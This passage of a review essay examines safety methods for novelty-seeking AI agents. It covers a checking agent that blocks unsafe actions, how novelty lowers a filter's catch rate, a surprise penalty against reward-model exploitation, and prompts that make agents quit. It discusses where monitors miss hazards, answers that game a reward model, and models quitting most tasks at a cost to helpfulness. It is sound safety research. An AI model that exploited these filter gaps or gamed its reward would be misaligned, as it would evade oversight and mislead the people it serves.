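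The closest test with language models is a small pilot in Liu's *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory* (2026). One agent proposes unconventional actions, a second looks for relevant ideas from distant fields, and a third checks every action before it runs. Liu put them in a simulated world where danger zones lay between the start and two remote discoveries. The table gives results for the more distant discovery, over 20 runs of 150 steps.

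| Version | Runs that reached the discovery | Unsafe actions proposed per run | Unsafe actions carried out per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95% | 39.5 | 0 |
| No checking agent | 25% | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt only | 75% | 31.6 | 10.1 |
| No unconventional agent | 5% | 24.4 | 0 |
| Debate among similar agents | 10% | 3.1 | 0 |

The check did not limit discovery here. Removing it made the agents more dangerous and less successful, perhaps because the breaches hindered their progress. Telling the agents to be careful was much less effective than blocking their actions. The debating agents proposed few unsafe actions, but they also rarely made progress.

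The zero in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu counts an action as unsafe if it triggers the safety check, so the check could hardly miss one. On AgentHarm, a public set of tasks designed to get agents to do harm, the system again allowed no breaches in 1,000 runs, and it blocked 4.8% of harmless commands. But the check's reliability depends on the model running it. When GPT-4o played all three roles, 2.1% of runs ended in a breach, and with DeepSeek-V3, 4.5% did.

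### How novelty weakens a filter

In Liu's simulated world, the check had the location of the danger built in. A real filter learns from past cases, so it may miss dangers in the unfamiliar cases that a novelty seeker looks for.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 new attempts, 20 of them hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of hazards lets one through on average. If novelty seeking favours cases unlike the filter's training data, the filter might catch only 80%, letting four through on average. The chance that at least one hazard gets through would then rise from 64% to 99%.

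The search may also become more dangerous as it moves into unfamiliar territory. If the share of hazardous attempts rises to 5% and the filter still catches 80%, ten get through instead of four. A second filter helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. If it catches 80% of what the first missed, it cuts the original four to 0.8. But two filters trained on the same data will tend to miss the same things.

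A filter also prevents some discoveries. If it wrongly blocks 4.8% of harmless attempts, the rate in Liu's AgentHarm test, the agent loses 47 of the 980 harmless attempts in this example. Those 47 may well be worth more than average, since a filter is most likely to wrongly block the strangest ideas.

The numbers are invented, but they show why researchers would need to measure a filter's catch rate when the agent is rewarded for seeking novelty. Developers can't infer that rate from how the filter performs in ordinary use.

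### Surprise as a penalty

If a filter is least reliable on unfamiliar cases, it would help to identify them. Curiosity researchers have worked on that problem for decades. One of their methods, random network distillation, measures unfamiliarity by one network's error in copying another, and adds that error to the agent's reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) subtracts it instead.

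They applied it to a common way of getting better answers from a language model, which is to generate many and let a reward model pick the best. This works up to a point. With hundreds of answers to choose from, some will be wrong in ways that happen to please the reward model, and it picks those. The corrected score is

cautious score = reward model's score − λ × (copying error)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.8, an answer with a score of 2.0 and a squared error of 1.5 drops to 0.8. A more ordinary answer with a score of 1.6 and a squared error of 0.3 drops only to 1.36, so it ranks higher.

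A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The copying network trained only on grade-school mathematics, so the other tests show how well the penalty transfers. In each cell, the first figure is the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers, and the second is the accuracy with all 512.

| Test | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
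| Grade-school mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline. On the harder tests, ignoring the reward model worked best because its scores there were so inaccurate. The penalty requires a modest amount of extra computation. Each answer needs two more passes through a network, which can run in parallel, and the method needs some training on ordinary, unlabelled answers.

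Two details matter for using this penalty on agents. First, it worked only when the copying network had to reproduce the reward model's internal features. With a random network as the target, as in the original curiosity method, accuracy with 512 answers was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the new method at the same penalty weight. The penalty therefore needs to measure surprise about something relevant. Second, the penalty favours conventional answers. In one example it moved a correct, neatly formatted solution from 976th place out of 1,000 to first. It would presumably lower the rank of a brilliant but oddly written one.

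This points to a conflict with novelty seeking. If S is the surprise, β the weight of a novelty bonus and λ the weight of the caution penalty, then

total = task reward + βS − λS = task reward + (β − λ)S

Combining a novelty bonus with a novelty penalty helps only if they measure different things. Otherwise they cancel, leaving a weaker bonus or a weaker penalty. A designer could reward a chemistry agent for an unusual hypothesis and penalize it for operating the equipment in an unfamiliar way. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and Yu and colleagues' experiments only involved choosing among written answers, which could not damage anything.

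### Quitting when unsure

An agent that recognises an unfamiliar situation still has to respond to it. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest response, stopping, with 12 models on ToolEmu. Plaut also used these simulated tasks, in which requests often leave out something important.

In one task, a user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With the standard prompt, the agent assumed the first was right. With a prompt that allowed it to quit, it noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. With a prompt that listed when it had to quit, it stopped and asked the user which address to use.

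On a scale from 0 to 3, the list of conditions raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Without the list, permission to quit raised safety by 0.17. The results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
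| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of the tasks and lost almost no helpfulness, probably because its helpfulness was low to begin with and it mostly quit tasks that it would have handled badly. ToolEmu's tasks are also designed to create trouble, and quitting so often would reduce helpfulness much more on clear, ordinary requests. Even on ToolEmu, GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its helpfulness, and the smallest Llama model did not follow the instruction.

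One of the prompt's conditions requires the agent to quit if it doesn't know enough to judge whether its actions might do harm. A good explorer is often in that position, so an agent that followed this rule strictly would explore very little. But the prompt also forbids quitting when the agent can first learn more through safe actions. This lets the agent explore cautiously, for example by reading the manual or trying the command on a copy before deciding. Bonagiri and colleagues did not test agents rewarded for novelty, so nobody knows whether such agents would still follow the instruction.

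### Must safety, speed and novelty conflict?

All of these methods seem to involve a trade-off, and Sheth and colleagues think this is unavoidable. They describe an "Impossible Triangle" of safety, speed and novelty, where speed is the rate at which a system produces new things. They write that "improving performance along any two dimensions necessarily degrades the third", and attribute this to the nature of open-ended exploration.

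They do argue for part of this, because new products are harder to predict and that makes them harder for people to check. In the filter example, when the catch rate falls from 95% to 80%, the developer can get back to one expected accident by cutting the number of attempts from 1,000 to 250. Allowing more novelty at the same level of safety then slows development to a quarter of its earlier speed.

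The calculation holds the quality of the filter fixed, and a better filter would restore the speed. Sheth and colleagues assert the word "necessarily" without deriving it, and offer only the example of OpenClaw. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while its public registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. Fast growth and poor security occurred together, but this doesn't show that slower growth would have been safer or that novelty contributed to the poor security, since a registry can fill up with insecure copies of the same idea.

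The claim also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that no system can have the greatest possible safety, speed and novelty all at once. This is nearly trivial, because few systems are safer than one that does nothing. The strong version is that any gain on two must reduce the third, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. For example, a novelty search in a simulated maze can run twice as fast without endangering anyone. Liu's pilot is a more interesting case because its simulated world contained hazards. Adding the checking agent cut breaches from 28.6 per run to none and raised the rate of discovery, within the same budget of steps.

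*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) reports a mathematical result that exploring safely requires almost no extra samples in reward-free learning, where an agent explores before it is given a goal. This setting is closely related to curiosity. The result applies to agents that start from a policy already known to be safe. However, standard bounds on the number of samples needed grow with the size of the environment. One that the paper cites is proportional to S²A/ε², for S states, A actions and a permitted error of ε, and S has no useful limit on the open web.

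A third candidate comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which an AI agent doing alignment research proposed ways to train a model to flatter users less or seek power less. In one version, another model rejected every proposal it did not find surprising enough. With this filter, the winning methods were much more novel, and they did better at reducing flattery and equally well at reducing power seeking. But the comparison counts only the proposals that passed the filter, and each rejection used up one of the agent's turns, so it can't show how much the filter slowed the agent down.

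The triangle is defensible only as a claim about systems that already make the best use of their resources. If reviewers have 40 hours a week, and a routine product takes one hour to check while a novel one takes four, they can properly check 40 routine products or 10 novel ones. A developer who wants 40 novel ones must hire more reviewers, build better tools or check less carefully. This ordinary limit on resources supports Sheth and colleagues' advice to decide openly how much novelty a given use can tolerate. They would allow more of it in art and games than in drug discovery.

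A serious counterexample would have to come from a system near that limit. Researchers could run selective discovery with two groups of agents that have the same model, computing power and hours of human review. One group would use the best existing safeguards and the other a new method. The hazards would have to be new to the safeguards' designers, or the test would have the same weakness as Liu's. If the group using the new method made at least as many discoveries per day, at least as novel by a measure fixed in advance, and caused fewer accidents, the supposed limit would apply only to the old method.
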